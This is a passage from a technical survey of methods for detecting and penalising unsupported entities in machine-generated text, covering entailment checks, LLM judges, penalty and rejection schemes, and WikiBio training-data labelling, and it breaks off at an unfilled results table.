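2. **Hallucinations:** all the facts together are the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis. If the text does not follow from the facts, it contains a hallucination.

A check passes only if entailment has the highest of the three probabilities. The paper's example is from the domain of E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions. The two input facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

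| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | pass |
| Both facts | The text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | hallucination |

Entity-set comparison would flag nothing here, because the invented part is a claim about children, not a name. The entailment model gets both verdicts right, but it gives contradiction a probability of 0.87, even though a place that welcomes children can still be a pub. A developer could not rely on these scores to distinguish text that contradicts the input from text that adds to it. The hallucination check also gives one verdict on the whole text and does not locate the error.

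On E2E, the method agreed with a script written for that dataset on whether a text had an error in 93% of outputs. Against expert labels, its accuracy was 98% on one system's outputs but only 70% on human-written descriptions, whose wording varies much more. On WebNLG, its confidence scores correlated at about 0.63 with crowdworkers' ratings, close to the 0.59 for BLEU, which, unlike this method, needs a reference text. Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 WebNLG disagreements by hand and sided with their own method in 42, so the ratings understate its accuracy somewhat.

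The model still raised false alarms, such as rejecting "cheap" for a price range of less than £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant listed as not family-friendly. Clumsy templates caused many more. With eight handwritten templates, 84% of the flags on the expert-labelled system outputs were correct, compared with only 36% when every fact used the same template ("The *property* of *subject* is *object*").

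### Omitted and distorted entities

Faille and colleagues reversed the entity comparison to look for omissions:

entity-based semantic adequacy = (input entities that the text mentions) / (entities in the input)

The monument sentence mentions three of the four input entities, so it scores 0.75. The missing entity is Adams County, where the monument is. An omission can therefore reveal a wrong relation, but only if the error leaves an entity out of the text. A sentence that placed the monument correctly but wrongly put Cumberland County to the south would score 1.0.

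The program that looks for mentions is more flexible than exact matching because it combines a tool that links names to database entries with approximate string matching, a dictionary of synonyms, a date parser and rules for pronouns. Its precision was 0.75 and its recall 0.74 against hand-labelled mentions in 25,173 WebNLG pairs. Among competition texts with at least one apparent omission, the adequacy score correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of meaning in 2017, and at 0.53 to 0.57 with three related ratings in 2020.

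By this measure, the 2020 systems left out at least one entity in 17% of their texts on average. But manual checks showed that the better systems had a larger share of false alarms among their omission flags. The share was 13% for one of the weakest systems, 52% for a much better one and 100% for the rule-based system with the fewest flags. All 51 of the rule-based system's flagged texts came from nine entities that the checking program failed to recognise.

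Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, call an entity distorted if the text mentions it with a partly wrong name or value. In one example, a fine-tuned BART turned Nurhan Atasoy into "Guran Ataturk", gave the State Award for Superior Achievement a name ending in "Excellence", and left out Turkey. The 2021 program reported the person and Turkey as missing but did not flag the altered award, presumably because most of its name was intact.

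Annotators checked 12,886 of BART's texts that the program had flagged and found 9,096 omissions and 9,034 distortions. Distortions are evidently common, but these counts do not show how often they normally occur, because the sample contained only flagged texts and many came from inputs unlike BART's training data. Pairs of annotators agreed fairly well (kappas of 0.56 to 0.69). The program did worse against their omission labels, with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.66. Its true recall may be lower, because nobody checked the texts it had not flagged.

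Faille and colleagues also looked for the source of these errors. Changing how BART chose each next word had a limited effect on which entities it omitted, and less on which it distorted. In most cases they could detect the problem in BART's encoder, the part that reads the input, which suggests that some of the information is lost before the model writes anything.

### Language models that locate the errors

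Two papers from August 2026 use language models to report individual errors. The first presents XQDT, the metric from Efimov-Zhang and colleagues that labels facts as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra. To train it, they altered correct pairs of data and text from WebNLG and E2E to create each kind of error. Deleting a fact from the data makes that fact extra in the text, and adding a related fact to the data creates an omission. Replacing one part of a fact, or swapping its subject and object, creates an incorrect fact. The swap doesn't change which names appear, so the training includes errors that entity-set comparison misses.

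The trained models beat a prompted GPT-5.1 by much less on real output than on these artificial errors. The table compares the trained model that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues chose for practical use, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with GPT-5.1 and with Dušek and Kasner's entailment method.

| Test | XQDT (Qwen3-8B) | GPT-5.1 | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human precision scores on one set of WebNLG pairs | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
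| Correlation with human precision scores for single texts, WebNLG 2020 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| F1 on single errors in a noisy, automatically written corpus | 0.69 | 0.68 | – |

Only the first test shows a clear difference between the methods. In a further test on E2E outputs, the methods had to identify texts that annotators had labelled as containing added information. Entailment reached an F1 of 0.32, and the XQDT models scored between 0.19 and 0.24. The annotators barely agreed on that label (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the low scores partly reflect unreliable labels.

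In the second paper, a cross-domain study, Song and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark errors directly. The prompt contains the data, the text and four error types: incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other. For each error, the model returns the phrase, the error type and a short reason. The researchers instructed the models not to count omissions and to accept rounded values, abbreviations and variant spellings, which should prevent many of the false alarms that exact matching produces.

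In the prompt's worked example, the data give only Aditi Bhagwat's occupation, television actor, and her date of birth, 18 January 1981. The text gives the year as 1991 and includes the claim that she "used to be a popular Indian television actor". An entity check could flag the date and "Indian", but it would miss "popular", which the data do not support, and "used to be", which misleadingly suggests that she is no longer alive.

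With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the average numbers of errors per text were:

| System | Wikidata entries | Ice hockey | Weather | Mobile phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the fine-tuned model's texts | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

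Most systems had the most trouble with the weather inputs, which cover several days at three-hour intervals. Newer models are now available, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for the best systems, but the mix of errors is more likely to apply to them. Across the five tasks, the best small model trained on a larger model's texts averaged 1.13 incorrect facts per text and only 0.05 statements that the data could not confirm. The same small model with only a prompt averaged 0.53 such statements, so training removed most of them. The remaining errors were mainly misreported data, which an entity check catches only when the wrong value appears nowhere in the input.

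### How far to trust a model's marks

The two judges in the study by Song and colleagues agreed closely on which systems made more errors (correlation 0.96), but less on the number of errors in a single text (0.67) and on which words were wrong (0.58). For uncheckable statements, the category closest to unsupported entities, the correlation for single texts was only 0.26. On one set of 48 weather texts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 phrases as uncheckable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as uncheckable and 57 as misleading. The judges evidently applied the two categories differently.

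Three researchers on the project also annotated 240 texts. Their error counts per system correlated with GPT-5.1's at between 0.73 for ice hockey and 0.94 for weather and phones, but each correlation is based on only four systems. A developer can reasonably use a judge like GPT-5.1 to choose between systems, though the evidence for using one to accept or reject a single text is much weaker.

Judges can also fail badly on a new kind of text. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) compared them with crowdworkers on 496 one-sentence hotel highlights that a language model had written from longer descriptions. GPT-4o marked 556 phrases as errors, often for nonsensical reasons, while each of two sets of human annotations had about 320. Gemma 3 marked 178, and o3-mini marked very few, but accurately.

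The F1 for overlap between GPT-4o's marks and a human set was between 0.19 and 0.29. The two human sets reached only 0.34 with each other on longer descriptions and 0.28 on shorter ones, so on the shorter descriptions GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Only 24% of the crowdworkers had passed the attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample of the human marks, they found that slightly over half pointed to no real error. These labels are too poor to establish how well the judges located errors. It is clearer that GPT-4o marked too many errors and o3-mini too few, though both models are now old.

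Word overlap did surprisingly well on a separate set of 120 highlights, each with about 20 human judgements. The share of a highlight's words that also occur in the description had a correlation of 0.63 with the judgements, compared with 0.67 for a recent entailment model. An older entailment model had a correlation of only 0.08, so a developer should test the specific model before relying on it.

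### Where a plain entity check is still the better tool

A plain entity check is most useful when a system produces a name, place or date that has no counterpart in the input. The RotoWire systems did this whenever they ended a report with the next fixture, which was not in their data. They generated an opponent and a day, usually wrongly. Of the 317 name errors that Thomson and Reiter counted, 290 were wrong teams or weekdays. An entity check finds any team that did not play in the game, and it does not have to interpret the sentence to do so.

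In an even plainer case, one of the hotel study's attention checks was a highlight for a Dubai hotel that promised views across the Hudson River to New Jersey and Liberty Island. Most crowdworkers failed the checks, but a program would immediately find that none of those places is in the hotel's description.

Such flags compare well in precision with those of more elaborate methods. Faille and colleagues used their name-linking tool to find entities with no match in the input, and it flagged 586 texts from the 16 systems of 2020. A manual check confirmed 536 of them, or 91%. Without the worst system, which produced 288 of the flagged texts, the share confirmed was 83%.

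The entity check is also cheaper and faster. An entity recogniser and a string comparison can run on an ordinary computer for every text a system produces, with no fee per text. Song and colleagues spent about $500 on their two judges, mainly because each request contained a long input table and detailed instructions. That is affordable for an experiment, but the fees would add up for a service that writes thousands of texts a day.

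An entity flag is also easy to explain and dispute. It marks a phrase that a search of the input did not find, and a customer or auditor can repeat that search. If the flag is a false alarm caused by an alias, adding the alias to the dictionary prevents it from recurring. An entailment score does not provide a phrase to search for, and a language model's stated reason itself needs checking. A developer can therefore run the entity check on every text and add a slower method to catch wrong relations, wrong calculations and omissions, which the entity check can miss.

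## From a flag to a decision: forms of penalty and the cost of false alarms

A flag has no effect until a developer attaches a consequence to it, either a soft penalty or a hard rejection. Gârbacea and Mei (2022) draw a similar distinction in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, a survey of text generation under constraints. They note that soft methods are usually easier to build but are likely to miss some of the requirements during generation.

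### Four forms of response

Let s be the score a text would get without the entity check, n the number of entities in the text, and u the number the checker flags. The constants λ and α set the strength of the penalty. The table applies each response to a short text with one flag among 5 entities and a long text with two flags among 20. Both texts have s = 0.80.

| Response | New score | Short text | Long text |
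|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deduction per entity (λ = 0.1) | s − λu | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Deduction by ratio (λ = 0.5) | s − λu/n | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Multiplying factor (α = 0.5) | s(1 − αu/n) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Removal | none | out | out |

The fixed deduction ranks the short text higher, while the two responses based on a ratio rank the long one higher. Either ranking is defensible. The fixed deduction suits a reader who acts on every name, because that reader cares about the number of errors. A ratio is fairer to long texts, but a generator can improve it by adding supported names that nobody needs.

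Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used a fixed penalty in training. A classifier labelled every entity in the training summaries, and each entity labelled non-factual received the same negative reward.

*HaWMPO* (2026), a robotics method, penalizes hallucination by multiplying the reward for a short run of actions by 1 − αH, where H is the run's average hallucination score. Such a factor deducts more from a high reward than from a low one. If the reward is negative, it raises the flagged output's score, because multiplying −1 by 0.9 gives −0.9.

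A system can remove a single entity as well as a whole text. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to list the entities it would mention before writing a summary, and then deleted the unsupported ones from the list. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, this lowered ROUGE-1 (which counts single words) from 47.8 to 44.9. On a second news dataset, the score fell only from 45.11 to 45.08.

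The difference probably comes from the reference texts. When Narayan and colleagues kept only training examples whose summary entities all occurred in the article, 62,700 of XSum's 204,000 examples remained, compared with 203,500 of 287,000 in the other dataset. ROUGE penalises a system for omitting what the reference text contains, so removal lowers the score more when the reference writers added many facts of their own.

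### Why a penalty on additions alone rewards naming nothing

All four responses depend only on the entities in the text. "He was a drummer" names no person or place, so it gets no flags and loses no points. It scores as well on the check as a full biography with no errors, and better than one with a single false alarm.

A generator trained on such a penalty alone can therefore only lose by naming something. Suppose an entity has a probability q of getting a flag. Naming it changes the expected reward by −λq, which is never positive. Now add a bonus g for each entity that the checker accepts. Naming the entity pays if

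g(1 − q) > λq, or equivalently q < g / (g + λ).

If the penalty is four times the bonus, the generator should name only entities with less than a 20% chance of being flagged. If it is 19 times the bonus, the limit is 5%. A developer who raises the penalty to reduce invented entities also makes the generator leave out correct entities that it is slightly unsure of, or that the checker often fails to recognise.

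The remedy is to charge for omissions too. Rawte, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *RADIANT*, do this for models that write news articles from passages retrieved by a web search. Their score, entity-context divergence, is lower for better texts and has three parts. One compares the words around each entity that the source and the text share. The other two are penalties:

missing-entity penalty = σ × (sum of the ranks of source entities absent from the text) / (number of shared entities)

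added-entity penalty = σ × (sum of the ranks of text entities absent from the source) / (number of shared entities)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the divergence scores, and an entity's rank is its rank within the text it comes from. Applied to the table for the drummer Michael Dahlquist, with every rank set to 1 for simplicity, the penalties are:

| Sentence | Shared | Missing | Added | Total penalty |
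|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, dates, "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25σ |
| Name, dates, "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.33σ |
| "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer" | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4σ |

Omitting entities no longer lowers the penalty, but the formula now penalizes short texts too heavily. The brief true sentence gets three times the penalty of the false one because the formula divides by the number of shared entities, and a short text shares few. For a text that shares none, such as "He was a drummer", the formula divides by zero. A developer who borrows the idea should divide by the number of entities in the input, which is the same for every candidate text.

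Rawte and colleagues use the score to train models by direct preference optimisation, a method that takes pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The text with the lower divergence is the preferred one. The training objective for a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻ is

log [π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)] + γ × [divergence(y⁻) − divergence(y⁺)]

where π is the model's probability for a text and γ is a weight. For a fixed pair of texts the second term is a constant, so it can't affect what the model learns. The penalties matter only through the choice of which text to prefer. Rawte and colleagues report that divergence fell over the course of training, but since they also used divergence to choose the pairs, this is weak evidence that the articles became more accurate.

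### The Entity Hallucination Index as a training reward

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, put rewards and penalties into a single number and trained a meeting summariser to maximise it. Despite its name, a higher index means fewer hallucinations:

EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

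The numerator contains the two desirable factors, EF (extractiveness), which measures entities correctly taken from the source, and PH (positive hallucination), which measures correct and useful additions. The other three factors measure faults. NH measures invented entities, OF measures too much attention to a few entities, and LF measures the omission of important ones.

In a later paper, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give a formula for each factor. With I, R and G as the sets of entities in the source, the reference summary and the generated summary, and vertical bars for the size of a set, the formulas are:

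- EF = 3|I ∩ R ∩ G| / (|I| + |R| + |G|)
- PH = 2|R ∩ G| / (|R| + |G|)
- OF = 2|I ∩ G| / (|I| + |G|)
- NH = the share of entities in G that are in neither I nor R
- LF = (|R| − |I ∩ R| + |I ∩ R ∩ G|) / (|R| + |G|)

Suppose a source has ten entities and the reference summary mentions four of them. The formulas then give these scores:

| Entities in the generated summary | EHI |
|---|---|
| The same four as the reference | 0.51 |
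| Two of the four | 0.47 |
| Two of the four and two invented | 0.42 |
| None (counting NH as zero) | 0.40 |
| One of the four and three invented | 0.36 |
| Four invented | 0.30 |

The order is sensible, with a faithful summary ranked above an empty one, but the gaps are small and two of the factors behave oddly. LF is meant to penalise omissions, yet it is 0 for the summary that names no entities and 0.5 for the one that names all four. OF rises with every entity taken from the source, including those that belong in the summary. The useful differences in reward come almost entirely from PH and EF, which both depend on the reference summary. Naming an entity that is in the reference but not in the source, like the band Silkworm in Dahlquist's biography, therefore raises the reward.

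Katwe and colleagues trained Flan-T5-Large, a Google model that accepts only 1,024 tokens at a time, so they split each transcript into overlapping chunks of up to 950 tokens, summarised the chunks separately and joined the results. A small entity recogniser identified the entities. The REINFORCE algorithm then raised the probability of summaries with a high index relative to others in the same batch.

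They report that the index ranged from 0.0 to about 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards. Entity F1 against the reference summaries was mostly below 0.5 before training, with many zeros, and frequently between 0.6 and 1.0 afterwards. In their example, the untrained model scored 0.12 after writing of a deal between IBM and Oracle, although IBM was not in the transcript. The trained model named Oracle and Microsoft and scored 0.52.

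These figures are hard to interpret. With every factor between 0 and 1, the formula can only produce values from 0.20 to 0.64, so it cannot produce 0.0 or 0.12. The paper gives ranges without averages. It also reports a "strong inverse correlation" between the index and F1 after training. That would mean that summaries with a higher reward matched the reference worse, but the paper's text describes the index and F1 as improving together.

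An outside test was discouraging. The team entered four smaller models in AutoMin 2025, a competition in writing meeting minutes. Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, report these results for English project meetings, with adequacy (how well the minutes capture the main topics) on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Minutes | Average words | Adequacy |
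|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 429 | – |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 388 | 3.67 |
| The four EHI entries | 36 to 78 | 1.00 to 1.08 |

On shorter sessions of the European Parliament, the best EHI entry scored 2.96 for adequacy and GPT-4 scored 4.78. A GPT model gave all the adequacy scores, and its scores on earlier entries correlated at only 0.17 with human scores. Even so, minutes of 36 to 78 words can't cover a long meeting.

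The reward may not have caused the brevity. Models of this kind already tend to write short summaries, and the competition did not include the same models without the EHI training. The project-meeting data replace the names of people, organisations, projects and places with numbered codes, which an ordinary entity recogniser may not find. If the recogniser missed them, the reward had little to measure. Developers still have good reason to track length and coverage alongside an entity-based reward, although the experiment does not establish that such a reward fails.

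### How false alarms add up

Hard rejection turns many small risks of a false alarm into one large risk for the whole text. Take a clean text with n entities, all of them supported, and suppose the checker wrongly flags each with probability f, independently of the others. One entity passes with probability 1 − f, so all n pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm, and so of rejecting the text, is

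1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A checker that accepts 95% of supported entities would therefore reject about 40% of texts whose entities are all supported.

| False-alarm rate per entity | 5 entities | 10 entities | 20 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% |

To keep wrongful rejections of ten-entity texts to 5%, a developer would need a false-alarm rate, f, of about 0.5% per entity. This rate depends only on how the checker treats supported entities, so it differs from the share of flags that are wrong (6.3% on WikiPerson), which also depends on how many real errors there are to flag.

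A fixed deduction for each flagged entity makes the same false alarms less harmful. The clean ten-entity text loses λ × 0.05 × 10 = 0.5λ on average, or 0.05 points if λ is 0.1. Other candidates lose similar amounts if they name similar numbers of entities, so the best one often still wins. But both the deduction and the filter favour texts with fewer names, because each name is another chance of a false alarm. At f = 0.05, the filter rejects a clean text with two entities only 10% of the time.

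A compromise is to reject a text only when it has two or more flags. This lowers the probability of rejecting the clean ten-entity text from 40% to 8.6%. But it also means accepting a text with exactly one real error, even when that error is correctly flagged, unless the text also has a false alarm.

False alarms are rarely independent. A checker that cannot match an alias to the data will flag it every time, so errors concentrate on certain inputs. In the extreme case where a text's entities are either all accepted or all flagged, the filter rejects only 5% of clean ten-entity texts. But generating another text then no longer helps. With independent errors, three clean attempts at the same input would all be rejected only 6% of the time. If the false alarm comes from the spelling of a customer's name, every attempt that includes the name will be rejected, and that customer will always get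 the fallback.

### When rejection is worth its cost

A rejected text has to be replaced by something, such as a fixed template, a text that an employee writes, or no text at all. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, H the harm of publishing the error, and C the cost of the fallback, including the value of any correct information it leaves out. Publishing the text has an expected cost of p × H, because the harm occurs only if the flag is right. Rejecting it costs C either way. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

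p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H.

If an error in a letter costs a company $50 to fix and an employee can write the letter for $10, the company should reject a flagged letter whenever the flag has more than a 20% chance of being correct. If the employee's letter costs $40, the company should reject only when that chance is above 80%.

This is a version of Chow's rule, a 1970 result about classifiers that may decline to answer. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. The best policy is to decline whenever the most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less, that is, when the chance of error is at least c.

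The value of p depends on the generator as well as the checker. Let b be the share of the generator's entities that are unsupported, and r the checker's recall. Correct flags then make up b × r of all entities, and false alarms (1 − b) × f, so

p = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

If a checker has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10% of the entities are unsupported, p is 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.045), or 67%. If a better generator brings the share of unsupported entities down to 1%, p falls to 15% with the same checker. The company with the $50 error and the $10 letter should therefore reject a text with one flag if it comes from the old generator, but publish it if it comes from the new one. If a text from the new generator has two flags and the harms add up, the expected cost of publishing is 2 × 0.15 × $50, or about $15. That is more than the letter costs, so the company should reject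 the text.

A developer only needs to know which side of the threshold p falls on, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, not its precise value. But a raw confidence score is a poor substitute for p. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh and colleagues used 17 language models to test detectors that rely on a model's own uncertainty, and found that those based on the probabilities of individual tokens flagged too much. A company that treated such scores as probabilities would reject too many texts. Checking a few hundred flags by hand, on output from the generator in use, gives a far better estimate of p.

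### When a large penalty and a filter choose the same text

Many systems generate several candidate texts and publish the one with the highest score. In these systems, a soft penalty can have the same effect as a hard rejection. The filter in the next table discards every flagged candidate and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains.

| Candidate | Score | Flags | Score with λ = 0.1 | Score with λ = 0.25 | Filter |
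|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | out |
| B | 0.85 | 1 | **0.75** | 0.60 | out |
| C | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | **0.70** | **0.70** |
| D | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | out |

The small penalty selects B, which has a flag, while the large one selects C, as the filter does. A large enough penalty makes the same choice as the filter whenever at least one candidate is clean. Let M be the highest score before the penalty and K the score of the best clean candidate. A flagged candidate loses at least λ, so its penalised score is at most M − λ. If λ is greater than M − K, every flagged candidate scores below K. The penalty doesn't change the scores of clean candidates, so the best of them wins. In the table, M − K is 0.20. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 is enough.

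*Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, minimising an objective plus a large enough penalty gives the same solutions as minimising the objective within the constraints. The two conditions that matter here are that at least one option satisfies the constraints and that the penalty grows fast enough as an option moves away from satisfying them. A count of flags meets the second condition because the smallest possible violation is one whole flag.

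A ratio meets it less well. One flag among 20 entities is a violation of only 0.05, so λ has to be 20 times as large to guarantee the same choice. A multiplying factor with α at its natural maximum of 1 may never guarantee it. With one flag among 20 entities, B would score 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81, still well ahead of C.

Suppose the checker raises a false alarm on C, so that every candidate is flagged. With λ = 0.25, C drops to 0.45 and the penalty selects B at 0.60, even though B's flag is correct. The filter selects nothing, so the system needs a fallback. Increasing λ cannot make the penalty reject every candidate, because a penalty only ranks them and one always comes first. Adding a minimum score for publication would make this possible, but that is a hard rejection.

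The equivalence also applies only to choosing among finished texts. In training, deleting a flagged example teaches the model nothing, whereas a negative reward makes the model less likely to produce that example again.

### A summariser that learns to reject

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, let a model learn for itself which entities to distrust. They fine-tuned BART on XSum after adding one more option to its vocabulary, a rejection token. At each entity token in a training summary, the model can either try to predict the token or assign probability to rejection. Let p_r be the probability of rejection, and ℓ the ordinary loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token when it does not reject. The new loss for that token is

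(1 − p_r) × ℓ − α × log(1 − p_r)

Rejection reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best p_r for a given ℓ, which is 1 − α/ℓ if ℓ is greater than α and zero otherwise. With α = 1, rejection lowers the loss only when the model gives the correct token a probability below e⁻¹, or 37%. With α = 2, the threshold is e⁻², or 14%. The parameter α therefore acts as the penalty for a rejection, like C in the expected-cost rule.

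Cao and colleagues tested the model on 835 human-labelled entities from machine-written summaries. For each entity, they gave the model the article and the summary up to that entity, and recorded whether it would reject at that point.

| Kind of entity | Number | Rejected with α = 1 | Rejected with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 701 | about 15% | 6.8% |
| – supported by the article | 583 | 13.0% | – |
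| – true but not in the article | 118 | 25.4% | – |
| Non-factual | 134 | 77.6% | 68.7% |

The first setting rejects 77.6% of the 134 non-factual entities, or 104, but it also rejects 15% of the 701 factual ones, or about 106, so half of its rejections are wrong. With α = 2, there are 92 correct rejections and 48 wrong ones, so two-thirds are correct.

Moving from α = 2 to α = 1 therefore stops 12 more false entities and loses about 58 more true ones. By the expected-cost rule, that is worthwhile only if publishing a false entity does at least five times as much harm as losing a true one, which is probably the case for a medical summary but not for a sports report. The method would be much weaker for a developer who wanted to exclude every entity that the source lacks, true or not, since it rejected only about 53% of those even with α = 1.

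Cao and colleagues do not print the rejection token in the final summary. They use its probability as a soft penalty while the model searches for the best wording:

score = log-probability of the summary − λ × (average of log[1 / (1 − p_r)] over its tokens)

One of their examples is a BBC article about a cancer research centre in Manchester. The reference summary mentions £12.8m of government funding, which the article does not. Ordinary BART produced six candidates, each saying that the university had been awarded a different sum, from £1.2m to £5m. Filtering those six would have left nothing, and applying a penalty to them after the search would still have selected one of the invented sums. The new penalty applies during the search, so it steered the model to a different sentence, which said only that details of the centre had been revealed.

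The benefit depended on the model having several partial sentences to choose from. When it kept only one at a time, its error rate was almost the same as ordinary BART's, and the rate fell rapidly as the number kept grew.

The study also compares the method with fixed deductions and with deleting training data that the model predicts poorly. The third column gives the share of entities that a classifier labeled non-factual.

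| Training method | Setting | Non-factual entities | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | – | 17.2% | 45.1 |
| Delete hard examples | strongest | 15.9% | 42.7 |
| Delete hard tokens | strongest | 19.9% | 35.5 |
| Fixed deduction per entity | 2 | 9.9% | 44.6 |
| Fixed deduction per entity | 4 | 7.5% | 43.0 |
| Learned rejection | no search penalty | 13.5% | 45.1 |
| Learned rejection | λ = 5 | 10.8% | 41.4 |

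The fixed deduction, Cao, Dong and Cheung's method, has the lowest error rate, but the comparison favours it because the classifier used to measure that rate also supplied its training reward. Two independent checkers of whole sentences rated more sentences faithful with learned rejection at λ = 5 than with the larger deduction (32% against 24% on one, and 43% against 41% on the other). In a human comparison on 150 articles, people preferred the summary from learned rejection at λ = 2 in 39% of cases and ordinary BART's in 23%.

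Of the three approaches, deleting data left the largest share of non-factual entities, although its strongest settings did about as well as the larger fixed deduction on the two sentence checkers. Items were deleted for having a high training loss, not for containing flagged entities, and a high loss can mean either that a fact is missing from the source or that it is hard to work out. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, which might learn to reject figures that require arithmetic. That would matter more in data-to-text than in news, because a half-time score or yearly total that the system has to calculate from the table may be what the reader wants to know.

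## WikiBio: deleting unsupported words from training text or labelling them

Learned rejection depends on how hard a word is for the generator to predict. Researchers working on WikiBio instead compared the training text with the tables, then either deleted the unsupported words or labelled them.

The example of the cyclist Kian Emadi, from Rebuffel and colleagues, shows why such words do harm. His reference text reads "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist", although his table gives no birth date or nationality.

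Training raises the probability the model gives each word of the reference text, given the table and the preceding words. The model can learn to copy "track" from the table, but it has nothing to copy for "british", so it can only learn how often each nationality follows "is a" in biographies with similar tables. If 60% of the texts about riders from British teams continue with "british", the loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 60%. A program that always picks the most likely next word will then call every such rider British.

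In *FactPEGASUS*, Wan and Bansal (2022) call this kind of error "imitative falsehood". They pretrained a summariser on text chosen for factual consistency and found that fine-tuning it on even a small number of non-factual examples could undo much of the benefit.

### A score for every word

Rebuffel and colleagues labelled the training text in four steps:

1. A tagger picks out the important words, which are nouns, names, adjectives and numbers.
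2. Each important word gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the table supports it.
3. A parser divides the sentence into statements, such as "born 29 july 1992", and every word in a statement gets the average score of its important words.
4. The program flags every word with a score of 0.4 or less.

A word that occurs in the table scores 1. For any other word, the program counts how often it occurs in texts whose tables contain the same record. If c is that count and M is the highest count that any word reaches for the record, the score is

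((c − 5) / (M − 5))², or 0 if c is 5 or less.

With M = 1,005, a word that occurs 505 times scores only 0.25, so a weak association has little effect. With a strong association, a table of golf results can support the word "golfer", which exact matching would flag as unsupported.

To test the labels, people marked the unsupported words in 300 sentences, each from a different table. The program's flags had a precision of 80.6% and a recall of 59.8%, and 87.5% of all words got the right label. By these figures, about 23 of every 100 words were unsupported. The program flagged 17 words per 100, 14 correctly and 3 wrongly, and missed 9 unsupported ones. An earlier labelling method had a precision of only 21.3%, about the same as flagging words at random.

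In one false alarm, the program flagged "excluding asia" in the reference text about the banker Alex Wilmot-Sitwell, although his table gives his area as "europe and emerging markets (ex-asia)". A developer who deletes the flagged words loses a fact that the table supports. Unsupported words that the program misses stay in the training text as if the table supported them.

### Three decoders in place of one

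The standard model in this experiment has an LSTM encoder that reads the table and an LSTM decoder that writes the text word by word. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Rebuffel and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the full reference texts and another on texts from which they had deleted the flagged words.

Their own system keeps every word but has three decoders, called branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. At each step it combines their internal states (d) in a weighted sum:

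d = w₁ × d(content) + w₂ × d(hallucination) + w₃ × d(fluency)

The weights depend on the label of the word that the model is learning to predict:

| Situation | Content | Hallucination | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a supported word | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training on a flagged word | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing a new text | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

One training sentence is "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", but his table does not give a nationality. When the model reaches "Italian", the content branch switches off and the hallucination branch switches on. The content branch therefore does not learn to guess nationalities, while the fluency branch still learns from complete sentences. When the system generates new text, a low weight on the hallucination branch limits the influence of what it learned from flagged words. This is a soft penalty because the system can still produce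 those words.

| Training method | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT F1 | Flagged words | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
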